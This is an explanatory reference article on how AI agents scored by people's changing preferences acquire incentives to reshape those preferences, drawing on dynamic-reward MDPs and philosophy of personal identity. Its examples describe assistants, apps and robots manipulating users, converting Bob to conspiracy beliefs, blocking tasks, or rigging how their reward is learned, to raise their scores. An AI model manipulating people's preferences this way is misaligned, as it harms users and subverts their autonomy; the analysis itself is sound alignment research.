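# Scoring AI agents by a person's present preferences: influence and time inconsistency

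## How an agent can be scored by preferences it is able to change

Developers usually try to make an AI system useful by working out what people want and training the system to provide it. But what people want changes over time, and a system that talks to someone every day, or picks what they read, can help cause that change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) introduces the problem with the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better for health reasons and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. When she later tells it to disregard all that and order her fast food, the assistant can follow either her earlier instructions or her present ones, but not both.

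In a second version of the story, the developers have trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health leads to more satisfaction than repeatedly encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her and supports her eating fast food, and she ends up truly satisfied. Alice might have found this outcome horrifying when she made her first request, but the assistant is scored by her final rating, and by then she endorses the outcome. Combining the wishes of several people is already hard, but the method of combining them does not normally change the people, whereas this assistant has helped to shape the preferences by which it is scored.

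### From a fixed reward function to a changing one

The standard model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. A *state* describes everything in the situation that matters for the decision, such as the time of day and what is in Alice's fridge. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as placing an order. A *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state, based only on the present state and the action. A *reward function* gives each step a number, with higher numbers for better steps.

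A *policy* is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each state, possibly with some randomness. The *horizon*, H, is the number of steps whose rewards count. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected sum of rewards over those H steps.

"Horizon" can mean the length of the whole episode or the planning depth, which is the number of steps an agent looks ahead each time it plans. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent can stay where it is and collect a steady reward, or leave for a larger reward that comes once, with nothing after it. If the episode lasts ten steps, the best policy is to stay for nine and leave on the tenth. But if the task has no end and the agent makes a new ten-step plan at every step, it never leaves, because each new plan starts with nine steps of staying.

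In an MDP the reward function sits outside the situation, and nothing the agent does can alter it. Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, is a tuple (S, Θ, A, T, R_θ):

- S is the set of states of the outside world.
- Θ is the set of preference states, written θ, that the person can be in.
- A is the set of actions.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′, when the world is in s, the person is in θ and the agent does a.
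- R_θ(s, a, s′) is a family of reward functions, one for each θ.

The transition function now changes the person's preferences as well as the world, and the same step can have as many scores as there are preference states. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, an app can either show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. The present Bob scores every showing at −100 and every step without one at 10. A showing turns him into a believer, who scores a showing at 100 and a step without one at −100. Each Bob's scores also cover the steps when he has the other's preferences, so the present Bob would want the app to hold back even if he did become a believer. No policy is best by both sets of scores. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, because the model by itself does not settle which Bob the app should serve.

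An ordinary MDP can also represent Bob's changing preferences, by including his frame of mind in the state and keeping a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues argue that this either leaves open which preferences should be used to score the agent or settles it without argument. The natural reading of such a model scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. Other possible objectives are to score the whole remaining plan by his preferences today, or to choose each action only for its immediate score. Carroll and colleagues also prove that once someone has picked an objective, an ordinary MDP can always express it, though the state may have to include the whole history. The DR-MDP is useful because it makes the choice of scoring preferences explicit, even though it makes no new objective possible.

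### What belongs in a preference state

Carroll and colleagues use θ for everything internal to a person that affects how they would rate what the agent does, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. They define it this broadly because methods that learn a reward function from human feedback pick up all of these at once, and may infer from people's clicks, for example, that people prefer clickbait. Informally, a person's reward function at a given moment is whatever the best available learning method would output if applied to that person at that moment.

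This definition is so broad that somebody who has just eaten breakfast and does not want another has a new reward function. Carroll and colleagues admit that this is debatable, and that it seems strange to say a reward function has changed when only a belief about the world has. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) builds on the DR-MDP but gives beliefs a separate variable. It also divides preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. Under this model, an assistant that misleads Alice about what is in a burger changes her beliefs, while one that gets her into the habit of eating burgers changes her preferences.

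The separation is useful, but it does not remove the need for judgement. As Carroll and colleagues point out, a designer who models beliefs separately will still want an objective that does not reward deceiving the person. The broad sense of θ is also hard to avoid for systems that learn from clicks and ratings, because a click does not show whether a taste, a belief or a passing mood produced it.

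### Influence and influence incentives

Alice might have gone back to fast food without any help. Her second request is therefore no proof that the assistant changed her, and to say that it did, one has to compare her with the Alice who would have existed otherwise. Carroll and colleagues make the comparison with an *inaction policy*, π_noop, which always takes an action that does nothing. Under this policy the person passes through some sequence of preference states θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1}. The probability distribution over such sequences is what they call the natural reward evolution. A policy π has *influence* if it leads to a different distribution:

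P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop).

An objective has an *influence incentive* in a given setting if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person, whether as a means to a higher score or as a side effect. If even one optimal policy leaves the person's development alone, there is no influence incentive, although an agent might still adopt an optimal policy that does influence the person.

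These definitions are deliberately broad. The inequality doesn't measure the size of a change, so a very slight shift in taste counts as influence, just as turning Bob into a believer does. It also doesn't measure whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to work out. While tired, Diana gives −100 to a nudge and 10 to being left alone. Once a nudge has energized her, she gives 100 to nudges and −100 to their absence. These are the same numbers as Bob's, yet many people will feel that the trainer may nudge Diana but the app may not influence Bob. This suggests that no formula using only the numbers will get both cases right. An influence incentive is best treated as a reason to look closely at what the change would be.

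The natural evolution is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe how Alice's preferences would have changed without an assistant. Researchers can at best estimate it for groups, by giving the system to some people at random and withholding it from others, and they have to decide what the others get instead.

### What doing nothing would mean

Carroll and colleagues assume that a do-nothing action exists, but they acknowledge that it is hard to define in practice. In one of their examples, a feed can serve either news or clickbait. They treat serving news as inaction because they expect that a recommender based on upvotes would do so by default, and they call this choice "somewhat arbitrary".

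Feeds illustrate the problem because a feed has to contain something. The usual stand-in for inaction is a reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used this baseline in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, an experiment with a randomized control group that had no personalized ranking and included nearly two million daily active accounts. Other researchers have compared a recommender with random recommendations, a different recommender, or no platform at all. There is no reason to expect these comparisons to give the same estimate of how much a feed changes people. *Lecture II* (2024), on how platforms distribute attention, raises the same objection to the word "amplification", which presupposes a baseline when it is unclear what that baseline would be.

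*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of work on agents that disturb their surroundings as little as possible, gives the empty string as an example of a chatbot doing nothing. But a person who confides in a chatbot and gets a blank message back will probably react to it.

A more severe form of the problem appears in work on side effects in robotics and control. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, observe that if an agent driving a car on a highway does nothing, the likely result is a crash. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) gives the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. An agent penalized only for making things worse than that default would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better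 baseline, but it is hard to define in a way that carries over to other tasks. Similarly, if the baseline for a support chatbot is silence in the middle of a person's crisis, almost anything it says could look good by comparison.

When the inaction begins also matters. Lindner and colleagues distinguish a baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start from one in which it has acted until now and then stops. Measuring from the start can give an agent a reason to undo its own work. In one example, an agent earns its reward by lifting a vase off a conveyor belt, then puts it back so that the world looks as if the agent had never acted. Measuring from the previous step removes that reason, but it also removes the agent's reason to clean up after itself. Lindner and colleagues add in a footnote that an agent that does nothing differs from one that was never deployed, because its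 presence alone can have effects.

For people, the difference between turning an influence off now and never having turned it on can be large. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users in the United States to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one became 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Volodymyr Zelensky positively. Their party identification did not change significantly. Among people who had already been using the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no comparable effect.

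This seems to be partly because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activist accounts, which they keep following after they turn it off. The two groups had chosen their original feeds themselves, so they may also differ in other ways. Still, if the explanation is right, a chronological feed is a poor stand-in for inaction for anyone who has used the algorithmic one, because the algorithm helped choose whom they follow. Carroll and colleagues' definition starts from the beginning of the episode, so the relevant comparison for them is with a person who never used the system, who is harder to find.

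### A small example to calculate with

Bob and Diana each have only two preference states, which makes gradual change hard to see. The following example, invented for this reference, has a continuous range of preference states.

An assistant picks one piece of content for a person at every step. The content has a strength a, which could be how spicy a recipe is or how sensational a video is. The person has a taste θ, on the same scale, and starts at θ = 0. The person scores the content by

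R_θ(a) = a − (a − θ)²,

and the next taste equals the strength of what the assistant has just served: θ_{t+1} = a_t.

The first term of the score is higher for stronger content, which has more to offer. The second is a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the content's strength and the person's taste. Content of strength 2 scores 2 − 4 = −2 for a person at taste 0, and 2 for a person at taste 2, since there is then no penalty. In the DR-MDP, Θ and A are both the number line, the outside world has a single state, and the transition function is deterministic.

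Serving a = θ leaves the taste unchanged and counts here as inaction. From the starting point, inaction means serving 0 at every step, with a score of 0 each time, so the natural evolution is a taste that stays at 0. Any policy that serves something else before the last step influences the person. The inactive choice depends on the person's current taste. If the assistant has already moved the taste to 2, inaction from then on means serving 2, and serving 0 would move the taste back.

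The example simplifies a lot. Real tastes do not come to match the latest serving in a single step, they drift for reasons unrelated to any assistant, and nobody can measure them exactly. Treating a = θ as inaction is also a stipulation, much like treating news as inaction in a feed. Inaction could just as naturally mean serving nothing, but then we would have to specify what happens to a taste when nothing is served.

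## Three ways to score by present preferences, and the case for each

A developer who wants to score an assistant by what the person wants at the time can choose from at least three objectives. An assistant's actions play out over time, and what the person wants may change along the way, so "at the time" could mean when something happens or when the assistant decides on it. In the formulas below, E means the expected value, and R_θ(s, a) is short for R_θ(s, a, s′).

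### The three formulas

The *real-time total* adds up the scores of all the steps, each under the preferences that the person has at that step. The agent looks for the policy with the highest

E[ Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t) ].

What happens each day is scored by the person's preferences that day. But the agent chooses its policy to maximize the total across all days, so what the person will want by Friday already affects what the agent does on Monday. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that learn by trial and error to collect clicks come close to this objective, because a click reflects what the user wants at the moment of clicking. For Alice, every evening counts equally and is scored by her standards that evening. Her earlier request to refuse fast food doesn't count on an evening when she no longer stands by it. If soothing her lowers her approval at first but raises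 it every evening afterwards, soothing her can produce the higher total.

*Present-preference planning* lets today's preferences score the future as well. At step k, the agent looks for the plan with the highest

E[ Σ_{t=k}^{k+H−1} R_{θ_k}(s_t, a_t) ],

carries out the first action of that plan, and then plans again at step k+1 using θ_{k+1}. Here H is the planning depth. The index t moves forward through the plan while the k under θ stays where it is, so today's preferences score even those steps at which the agent expects the person to want something else. On the first day, Alice's assistant plans to refuse fast food for as far ahead as it looks, as she asked. On the day she changes her mind, it drops that plan and makes another that serves her new wishes, also for as far ahead as it looks.

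*Single-step scoring* counts only the present step. The agent picks the action a with the highest expected R_{θ_t}(s_t, a). Alice's preferences tonight determine the score for tonight's meal, and next month matters only if she has it in mind when she rates the meal. The assistant serves vegetables while she wants vegetables and orders fast food when she asks for it, without planning to make her want either.

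All three objectives score by preferences that change as Alice does. Scoring by her initial preferences would hold her to her first request for good, and scoring by her final preferences would judge every earlier meal by what she ends up wanting.

These ways of scoring can give very different results, as the example of the assistant that serves content of varying strength shows. Suppose the assistant serves strength 2 three times to someone whose taste starts at 0. The person's taste is 0 at the first serving and 2 at the other two, so the real-time total is −2 + 2 + 2 = 2, which is better than the 0 for doing nothing. Present-preference planning at the first step scores all three servings by a taste of 0, which gives −2 each time and −6 in total, so doing nothing scores higher. Doing nothing also scores higher under single-step scoring, which compares only the first −2 with 0. But if the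 person's taste had reached 2 by the second step, a new plan made then would score the two remaining servings at 4 in total, whereas the plan made at the first step scored them at −4.

### Adding the preferences to the state

Putting the person's preferences into the state of an ordinary MDP does not avoid this choice. A step in the enlarged model runs from (s_t, θ_t) to (s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}), so its reward has the form

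R(s_t, θ_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}),

which contains two preference states. When the app shows Bob his first conspiracy video, the Bob before the step gives it −100 and the Bob after the step gives it 100. The reward function has to return one number.

The natural reading uses θ_t and disregards θ_{t+1}. Carroll and colleagues point out that this is the same as the real-time total. A modeller can easily adopt it without meaning to, because it needs only the current θ in the state. A modeller who does not adopt it still has to say whose preferences count.

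A single reward function can account for hunger by including it in the state and giving a meal a higher score when the person is hungry. This works because the person, hungry or full, wants food to arrive when they are hungry and not when they are full. Bob's preferences before and after his conversion do conflict, since the present Bob objects to conspiracy videos even for times when he would be a believer. The enlarged model has one entry for a believer watching such a video, and if the modeller fills it with the believer's score, the model cannot also record what the present Bob thinks. This omission matters because people often care a good deal about how others would treat them in a state they are not in now, and many would object today to a future in which someone manipulates them and they are happy about it.

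The DR-MDP can record that objection, but it can represent a person's wishes about their own preferences only indirectly. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018), a book on how to make decisions when one's values may change, describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. R_θ(s, a, s′) scores what happens in the world and doesn't take his next preference state as an input, so it can represent this wish only by giving high scores to actions that would change him. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which matters because an agent would have to know about the wish to serve Giang's present preferences faithfully.

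### Arguments for the present self

Philosophers have mostly discussed the authority of present preferences as a question about a person's own choices. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, holds that whether someone acted prudently depends on that person's own concept of the good, not anyone else's. He then raises the difficulty that people's values change throughout their lives. There are several arguments for giving the present self authority, but they support different formulas.

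The real-time total scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. Carroll and colleagues give the intuition for this: a moment goes well for someone if it suits them, and it can only suit the person living through it, with the preferences they have then. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, defends a related view about whole lives. He imagines someone who will prefer being unmarried if they marry and will prefer being married if they do not. In his view, the unmarried self's preference about the marriage is irrelevant, because what counts is how you feel about a life while you are leading it.

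This makes a practical difference in one of Pettigrew's cases. Aneri can train as a police officer or take a job in conservation. With her present values, she would enjoy conservation and find police work frustrating, because it leaves little room for self-direction. But police training would probably lead her to value conformity more, and police work would then suit her very slightly better than conservation suits her now. If the career is long enough to make up for the frustrating start, the real-time total favours the police. Present-preference planning favours conservation, because it scores the whole career by Aneri's present values. Single-step scoring probably does too, because it counts only the first day.

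The argument from living through the moment has two problems. The first is that people want things that make no difference to how any moment feels. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considers someone whose strongest desire is to solve a scientific problem. If they wrongly believe they have solved it, every moment feels as it would if they were right, but they have not got what they wanted.

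The other problem is that the argument covers who should score a moment once it comes, but not which person an agent should bring into being to do the scoring. Carroll and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a case in which the agent can either intervene or hold back. The person starts with preferences that give 5 to holding back and 0 to an intervention. An intervention changes their preferences to ones that give 25 to holding back and 20 to an intervention, and holding back returns them to their original preferences. Holding back scores higher under both sets of preferences. But over three steps, holding back throughout earns 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while intervening twice and then holding back earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Maximizing the real-time total therefore means choosing interventions that every self opposes, even though each self scores its own moment. One can also question whether scores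 from different preference states can be added, but a defender of the real-time total has to assume that they can.

Parfit offers a different argument, which starts from the position of someone making a decision. His target is the *self-interest theory*, which says that each of us has most reason to do whatever is best for our own life as a whole, counting all of its parts equally. Against it he sets the *present-aim theory*. In its simplest version, this says that each of us has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil our present desires. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

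1. The self-interest theory allows a person to disregard a desire because it is someone else's.
2. A person who is deciding asks "What shall I do now?", and "now" picks out one time just as "I" picks out one person.
3. A theory that gives special status to the person deciding should therefore allow special status to the time of deciding.
4. So a person may also disregard a desire that is not theirs now.

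A self-interest theorist can reject the third step and say that it matters who has a desire but not when they have it. Parfit replies with an example from his own life. From the age of 7 to 24 he wanted above all to be a poet, and he wanted this even if his desires later changed. He then lost the desire, though he thought no less of poetry. Most people would find it hard to believe that he still has a strong reason to write poems. But if his old desire no longer counts because it is past, the self-interest theorist needs to explain why a future desire should count as much as a present one.

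Of the three formulas, present-preference planning fits this theory best, because present desires can be about any time. Parfit's examples include wanting Venice to survive after one's death, and single-step scoring would ignore nearly everything such a person wants. The real-time total is in one respect closer to the theory Parfit attacks, because it counts every moment of the person's life equally.

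However, the theory needs some work before it can support an assistant, because Parfit does not defend acting on whatever a person happens to want. One version appeals to what the person would want after ideal deliberation, knowing the relevant facts, thinking clearly and free from distorting influences. Another adds that some desires are irrational in themselves. For most of the discussion, he assumes that people know the facts and think clearly. A preference state in the broad sense includes moods and false beliefs, so a click late at night may be far from the kind of desire he has in mind.

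The theory is also about what Alice has reason to do, and it does not follow that someone acting for her should do the same. Parfit himself thinks doctors are right to choose, for an unconscious patient, the operation that causes the least total suffering over the patient's whole life, even if all of that suffering falls within one period.

An argument from autonomy is better suited to helpers. Competent adults have the right to make the final decision about how others treat them in matters that are their own business. Only the present self can exercise that right, because earlier and later selves are not there to give or withdraw consent. So a helper should do what the person asks now, even if the person would later be glad if it had done something else. Parfit compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order not to. If he then tells them to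 ignore his earlier orders and retreat, they should retreat.

This argument counts against the real-time total. Carroll and colleagues note that nudging the tired Diana to exercise, on the grounds that her energized self is her better self, risks paternalism, since she may be right to want to be left alone. Her later approval does not settle the matter either. In a paper on nudges, which steer choices without forcing them, Pettigrew discusses L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's worry that people asked afterwards whether a nudge was legitimate will sometimes say yes only because the nudge changed their values.

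But the same worry applies to present approval once an agent has been acting for a while. The person an assistant consults on day 100 is the later self of the person it met on day 1, and if its advice helped shape her wishes, following them respects her less than it seems to. The general's second order would carry less weight if his own troops had talked him into it. Present-preference planning and single-step scoring respect a person's autonomy only to the extent that her present wishes are still her own, and neither formula includes a check for this. Parfit also makes exceptions to the rule that the latest wish prevails, for people whose judgement is clouded by addiction, extreme stress or pain, or by extraordinary temptation, like Odysseus tied to the mast while the Sirens sang.

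### Arguments for earlier and later selves

The traditional view of prudence gives the present no special status. Parfit quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel's formulation, that there is reason now to promote whatever there will be a reason for later. If I can foresee that a toothache next week will give me a reason to see a dentist, I have a reason to book an appointment today, whether or not I feel like it.

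Parfit has an example of what can happen without this principle. He imagines a man who cares about his future in the usual way, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. The man would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday, although he knows he will mind the pain as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. A present-aim theorist can fairly reply that this pattern of concern is irrational and so gives him no good reason, but that reply relies on a standard that does not come from the man's own preferences. An agent that plans by his present preferences has no such standard and would book the operation for Tuesday.

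Giving equal weight to the future is much less convincing when a person's values change. Parfit uses Nagel's example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity, risk and strong emotions, but believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. Nagel describes two possible responses. The young man can give his future values no weight because he thinks them worthless, or he can treat both sets of values as mere preferences and make sure he can still become respectable later. The self-interest theory requires the second. Parfit thinks that requirement is a mistake, because nobody can rationally give equal weight to what they believe is justified and what they believe is contemptible.

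Saying that people grow wiser with age does not help. If the young man thinks his later view will be better justified, and he knows what that view is, he has in effect already changed his mind. He might instead doubt that he is more likely to be right now than later. But then he has equal reason to doubt that he is more likely to be right than other people, and the argument leads him to give weight to everybody's values, which goes far beyond prudence.

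This argument is strong from the young man's own point of view but weaker for an assistant that acts for him. He cannot give the two sets of values equal weight, because he holds one and rejects the other. An assistant need not share either set, so it could weigh both without contradicting itself. Whether it should is again partly a question of autonomy.

Earlier selves also have a claim, and the best-known case for it is Parfit's young Russian nobleman. He is a socialist who expects to inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he fears that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. In middle age he does ask, and tells her that he releases her from the promise.

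On the usual view of commitments, he can do this as long as he is of sound mind. But Parfit thinks that his wife could reasonably still feel bound. She may think that when he lost his ideals, a later self replaced the man she married. If so, the person she made the promise to is no longer there to release her. This draws on Parfit's *reductionist* view of personal identity, according to which being the same person over time consists only in physical and psychological connections, and the psychological ones can weaken over the years.

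When Alice asks her assistant to ignore what she said before, it is in much the same position as the wife. One objection is that talk of successive selves would let people escape any obligation, since a bank robber could blame this morning's self. Parfit answers that others would see such a claim as insincere, and that the wife did not adopt her belief for convenience. But an assistant would need to tell an ordinary change of mind from a change of self, and Parfit says there are no fixed criteria for this. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that the example is more complicated than he supposes, and that living with his view of persons might be far harder than he allows.

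The reductionist view is also a problem for the real-time total. Parfit asks whether it is fair to impose a hardship on a child for the greater benefit of the adult the child will become. Most people think it can't be unfair, since the same person benefits. But if child and adult are only weakly connected, the case begins to resemble making one child suffer for another's benefit. Parfit (1986), in *Comments*, therefore treats compensation between moments of one life as just as problematic as compensation between different people. In the real-time total, the later contentment of a converted Bob makes up for the early distress of the Bob who wanted no conspiracy videos. On the reductionist view, it is doubtful that the later Bob's enjoyment compensates the earlier Bob.

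Christine Korsgaard resists dividing people up in this way. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, she argues that we have practical grounds for thinking of ourselves as unified agents, whatever the metaphysics of personal identity turns out to be. Someone with conflicting motives has to resolve the conflict in order to act. Much the same seems true over time. The present self needs later selves to cooperate for most of what it wants, and a person who treated them all as strangers could hardly train for a career or raise a child. Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, argues that Kantian replies of this kind fail to break the link between Parfit's view of identity and his conclusions about rationality. Even if Korsgaard is right, a need for unity does not settle which preferences should prevail when they conflict. It mainly counts against an agent that attends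 to one moment at a time.

Pettigrew treats himself as a kind of corporate entity made up of selves with different values, and in his book he argues for basing decisions on a weighted average of what those selves value. Present-preference planning gives all the weight to the present self each time it plans, while the real-time total gives the weight for each moment to the self who lives through it. An average could avoid both extremes and give Alice's first request some force without making it binding forever.

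It also requires someone to choose the weights and to put the values of different selves on a common scale. Pettigrew came to the subject through deciding whether to adopt a child, and he can choose the weights for that decision himself. For Alice's assistant, the developers would probably choose them, and would also have to decide how much weight to give a self who will exist only if the assistant brings her about.

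## Why the sum of momentary scores rewards changing the person

Under the real-time total, each self scores only the steps at which that self exists. An agent that can affect which selves exist, and for how long, can therefore raise the total by replacing a self who gives low scores with one who gives high scores. The scoring might be fair if the agent had no such influence.

### Bob over two steps and over three

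The conspiracy example from Carroll and colleagues shows this. The original Bob gives −100 to being shown a conspiracy theory and 10 to a step without one, while the believer gives them 100 and −100, respectively. Whenever the app does nothing, the believer becomes the original Bob again.

Over two steps, doing nothing earns 10 + 10 = 20. Two showings earn −100 from the original Bob and 100 from the believer, for a total of 0. The two mixed plans total −90 and −200, so the app leaves Bob alone. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30, while three showings earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Converting Bob is then optimal, and each further step widens the difference by 90 points.

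The original Bob objects to all three showings and would score them −300 in total. But the sum includes only his first objection, because his preferences have changed by the second step and the new ones score the later showings. A stronger objection would only delay the point at which converting him gives a higher total than leaving him unchanged. If he scored a showing at −800 instead of −100, that would take eleven steps.

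The app can arrive at this plan without a separate goal of changing Bob. He reacts to what he sees in predictable ways, and a system that learns to collect the highest total will learn to exploit this if it can. Experiments are needed to show whether deployed recommenders do so. The app will also not drop the plan halfway, because it chooses every later step to maximize the same total. A two-step horizon protects Bob here, though shorter horizons do not always prevent influence.

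### A general condition for influence

Carroll and colleagues chose Bob's numbers to make a point, so it is fair to ask how much depends on them. Their Theorem 1 covers a whole class of cases, which meet the following conditions:

- The model is finite, and the person has only two possible preference states, θ_old at the start and θ_new.
- Every transition is deterministic.
- The person moves to θ_new only if the agent takes one particular influence action in one particular state, which the agent is able to reach.
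- Once in θ_new, the person cannot return to θ_old.

The theorem compares the two preference states by their average score per step in the long run. For a policy π that starts from world state s and preference state θ, this is

r̄(π, s, θ) = lim_{h→∞} (1/h) U_h(π, s, θ),

where U_h is the real-time total over the first h steps. Let s₀ be the starting state, s⁺ the state just after the influence action, and Π_old the set of policies that never bring about θ_new. Suppose that for some policy π and some ε > 0,

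r̄(π, s⁺, θ_new) − max_{π′ ∈ Π_old} r̄(π′, s₀, θ_old) > ε.

If the agent can get a higher average score from the changed person than it could ever get from the original one, the real-time total has an influence incentive for every sufficiently long horizon, meaning that every optimal policy changes the person.

To prove this, Carroll and colleagues construct a policy that takes the shortest route to the influence action and then follows π. (If π involves chance, they replace it with a deterministic policy that does at least as well.) The steps before the change may score very badly, but their number is fixed, so their effect on the average goes to zero as h grows. In the long run, the constructed policy therefore beats each policy in Π_old by more than ε per step, so its total lead exceeds εh for large h. Since there are finitely many policies to compare, it beats them all when the horizon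 is long enough, and no policy that leaves the person alone can then be optimal. Policies that vary with the time step are more numerous, but in a finite deterministic model they can gain only a bounded total over the best long-run average, so the result holds against them too.

This condition does not depend on whether the person objects to the change or whether the change is good for them. A more unpleasant transition only requires a longer horizon to make up for it. The theorem does not apply to Bob's case as described, because doing nothing restores his original preferences. If his conversion were permanent, the theorem would apply, with a long-run average of 100 for the believer and 10 for the original Bob.

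The incentive to change the person disappears when the changed self would give lower scores. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's story about wanting to be a poet. In their version, Derek has that ambition but would come to dislike the life if he took it up. An assistant that maximizes the real-time total doesn't encourage him, because he would then give −10 to every step he spent as a poet. As in Bob's conversion, the agent favors the self who will give higher scores, though here the result looks sensible.

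An agent can also change a person's preferences without persuasion. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot helping a person in the cooking game Overcooked, where the person can carry onions to the pots or plates of soup to the counter. Besides the game's score, the person gets enjoyment from each task, and doing a task makes them like it more. A soup takes three onions but only one plate, so someone who likes only onions can get 3 points of enjoyment per soup, while someone who likes only plates can get 1. If the person starts out liking plates, the robot has an incentive to block the plates until the person gives up and carries onions. The gain is only 2 points, compared with 25 for a finished soup, but this version gives no reward for finishing quickly, so the gain can be enough to make blocking worthwhile.

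### The content example over many steps

Theorem 1 does not cover the assistant that serves content of varying strength, because the person's taste can take any value and can move back. But we can solve this case exactly. Let a_k be the strength served at step k, for k = 1, …, N, and let a₀ = 0 be the starting taste. The person's taste when step k begins is a_{k−1}, the strength served last, so step k shifts it by d_k = a_k − a_{k−1}. The score at step k is a_k − d_k².

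Each strength is the sum of all the shifts so far. A shift at step k therefore raises the strength served at that step and at every later one, which makes N − k + 1 steps, while the person pays the penalty for it only once. The real-time total is

Σ_{k=1}^{N} [ (N − k + 1) d_k − d_k² ].

Each shift appears in only one bracket, so we can choose each one separately. Setting the derivative to zero gives

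d_k = (N − k + 1)/2,

and the highest total is N(N + 1)(2N + 1)/24. For ten steps, some of the values are:

| Step | Shift in taste | Strength served | Score by the taste at that step | Score by the starting taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | −20 | −20 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 9.5 | −10.75 | −80.75 |
| 3 | 4 | 13.5 | −2.5 | −168.75 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 17 | 4.75 | −272 |
| 7 | 2 | 24.5 | 20.5 | −575.75 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 27.5 | 27.25 | −728.75 |

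The total is 96.25, compared with 0 for doing nothing and 25 for single-step scoring. Single-step scoring counts the benefit of each shift only once, so it moves the taste by just 0.5 at a time. To reach 96.25, the assistant serves the person three things in a row that they dislike at the time, and the running total does not become positive until the seventh step. Judged by the person's original taste, the ten servings total −4,061.75.

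A longer horizon makes the first serving harsher because there are more steps over which to recover the loss. With a hundred steps, the first serving has strength 50 and scores −2,450.

No real taste can grow forever, and a ceiling on its strength would limit how far the assistant could push it. The more important assumption is in the first term of the score, which makes strong content worth more than mild content to someone who is used to it. Without that term, the score would be −(a − θ)², no content could score higher than content that matches the person's taste, and leaving the taste at 0 would be optimal. The assistant could change the taste just as easily, but it would have no reason to.

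### When every self would rather be left alone

Bob's two selves disagree, so any choice goes against one of them. But in Carroll and colleagues' case of an agent that can intervene or hold back, both selves prefer that it hold back. The original person gives 5 to holding back and 0 to intervening, and the changed person gives 25 to holding back and 20 to intervening.

The plan with the highest real-time total is still to intervene at every step except the last. Over three steps, it earns 45, against 15 for holding back. But if each self scores all three steps, the original person gives this plan 5 points and holding back 15, and the changed person gives them 65 and 75, so both think the plan is worse by 10 points. Even with only two steps, the real-time total favors intervening, by 25 to 10.

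The changed person scores everything the agent can do exactly 20 higher than the original person does. Adding the same number to all of someone's scores doesn't change what they would choose, so in that sense the two selves have the same preferences. The agent changes the person only to gain the extra 20.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a related problem in agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. In its example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue, and the answer settles what will count as success. Becoming a banker brings a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor brings 1. The mother is certain to say banker and the father doctor. Asking the mother also loses the child 1 point, whichever career is the right one. The child will still ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 that follows from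 asking the father. Yet asking the father would have been better by either standard: worth 10 instead of 9 by the banker's, and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor's.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's behaviour can change, on average, which reward function it learns. They prove that an agent whose process is not riggable never chooses a course of action that is sure to score worse under every reward function it might learn. If the process is riggable, some relabelling of the reward functions will lead the agent to choose one. In a small simulated grid, their agent learned to ask the mother, although her answer was never in doubt, and scored 9.5 points instead of the 9.9 it would have earned by going straight to the money. In their setting, one learned function scores the whole episode, so the theorem does not carry over directly to a sum of momentary scores,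 but in both settings an agent can gain by influencing how it is scored.

Philosophers knew of this problem with sums well before anyone applied it to AI agents. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, part of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that someone injects you with an addictive drug. From then on, you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and you always have a supply. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. You did not want to become an addict, and you will always regret it, but those desires are weaker than the one you fulfil each morning. A theory that adds up fulfilled desires therefore implies that the first injection made your life better, which Parfit finds implausible.

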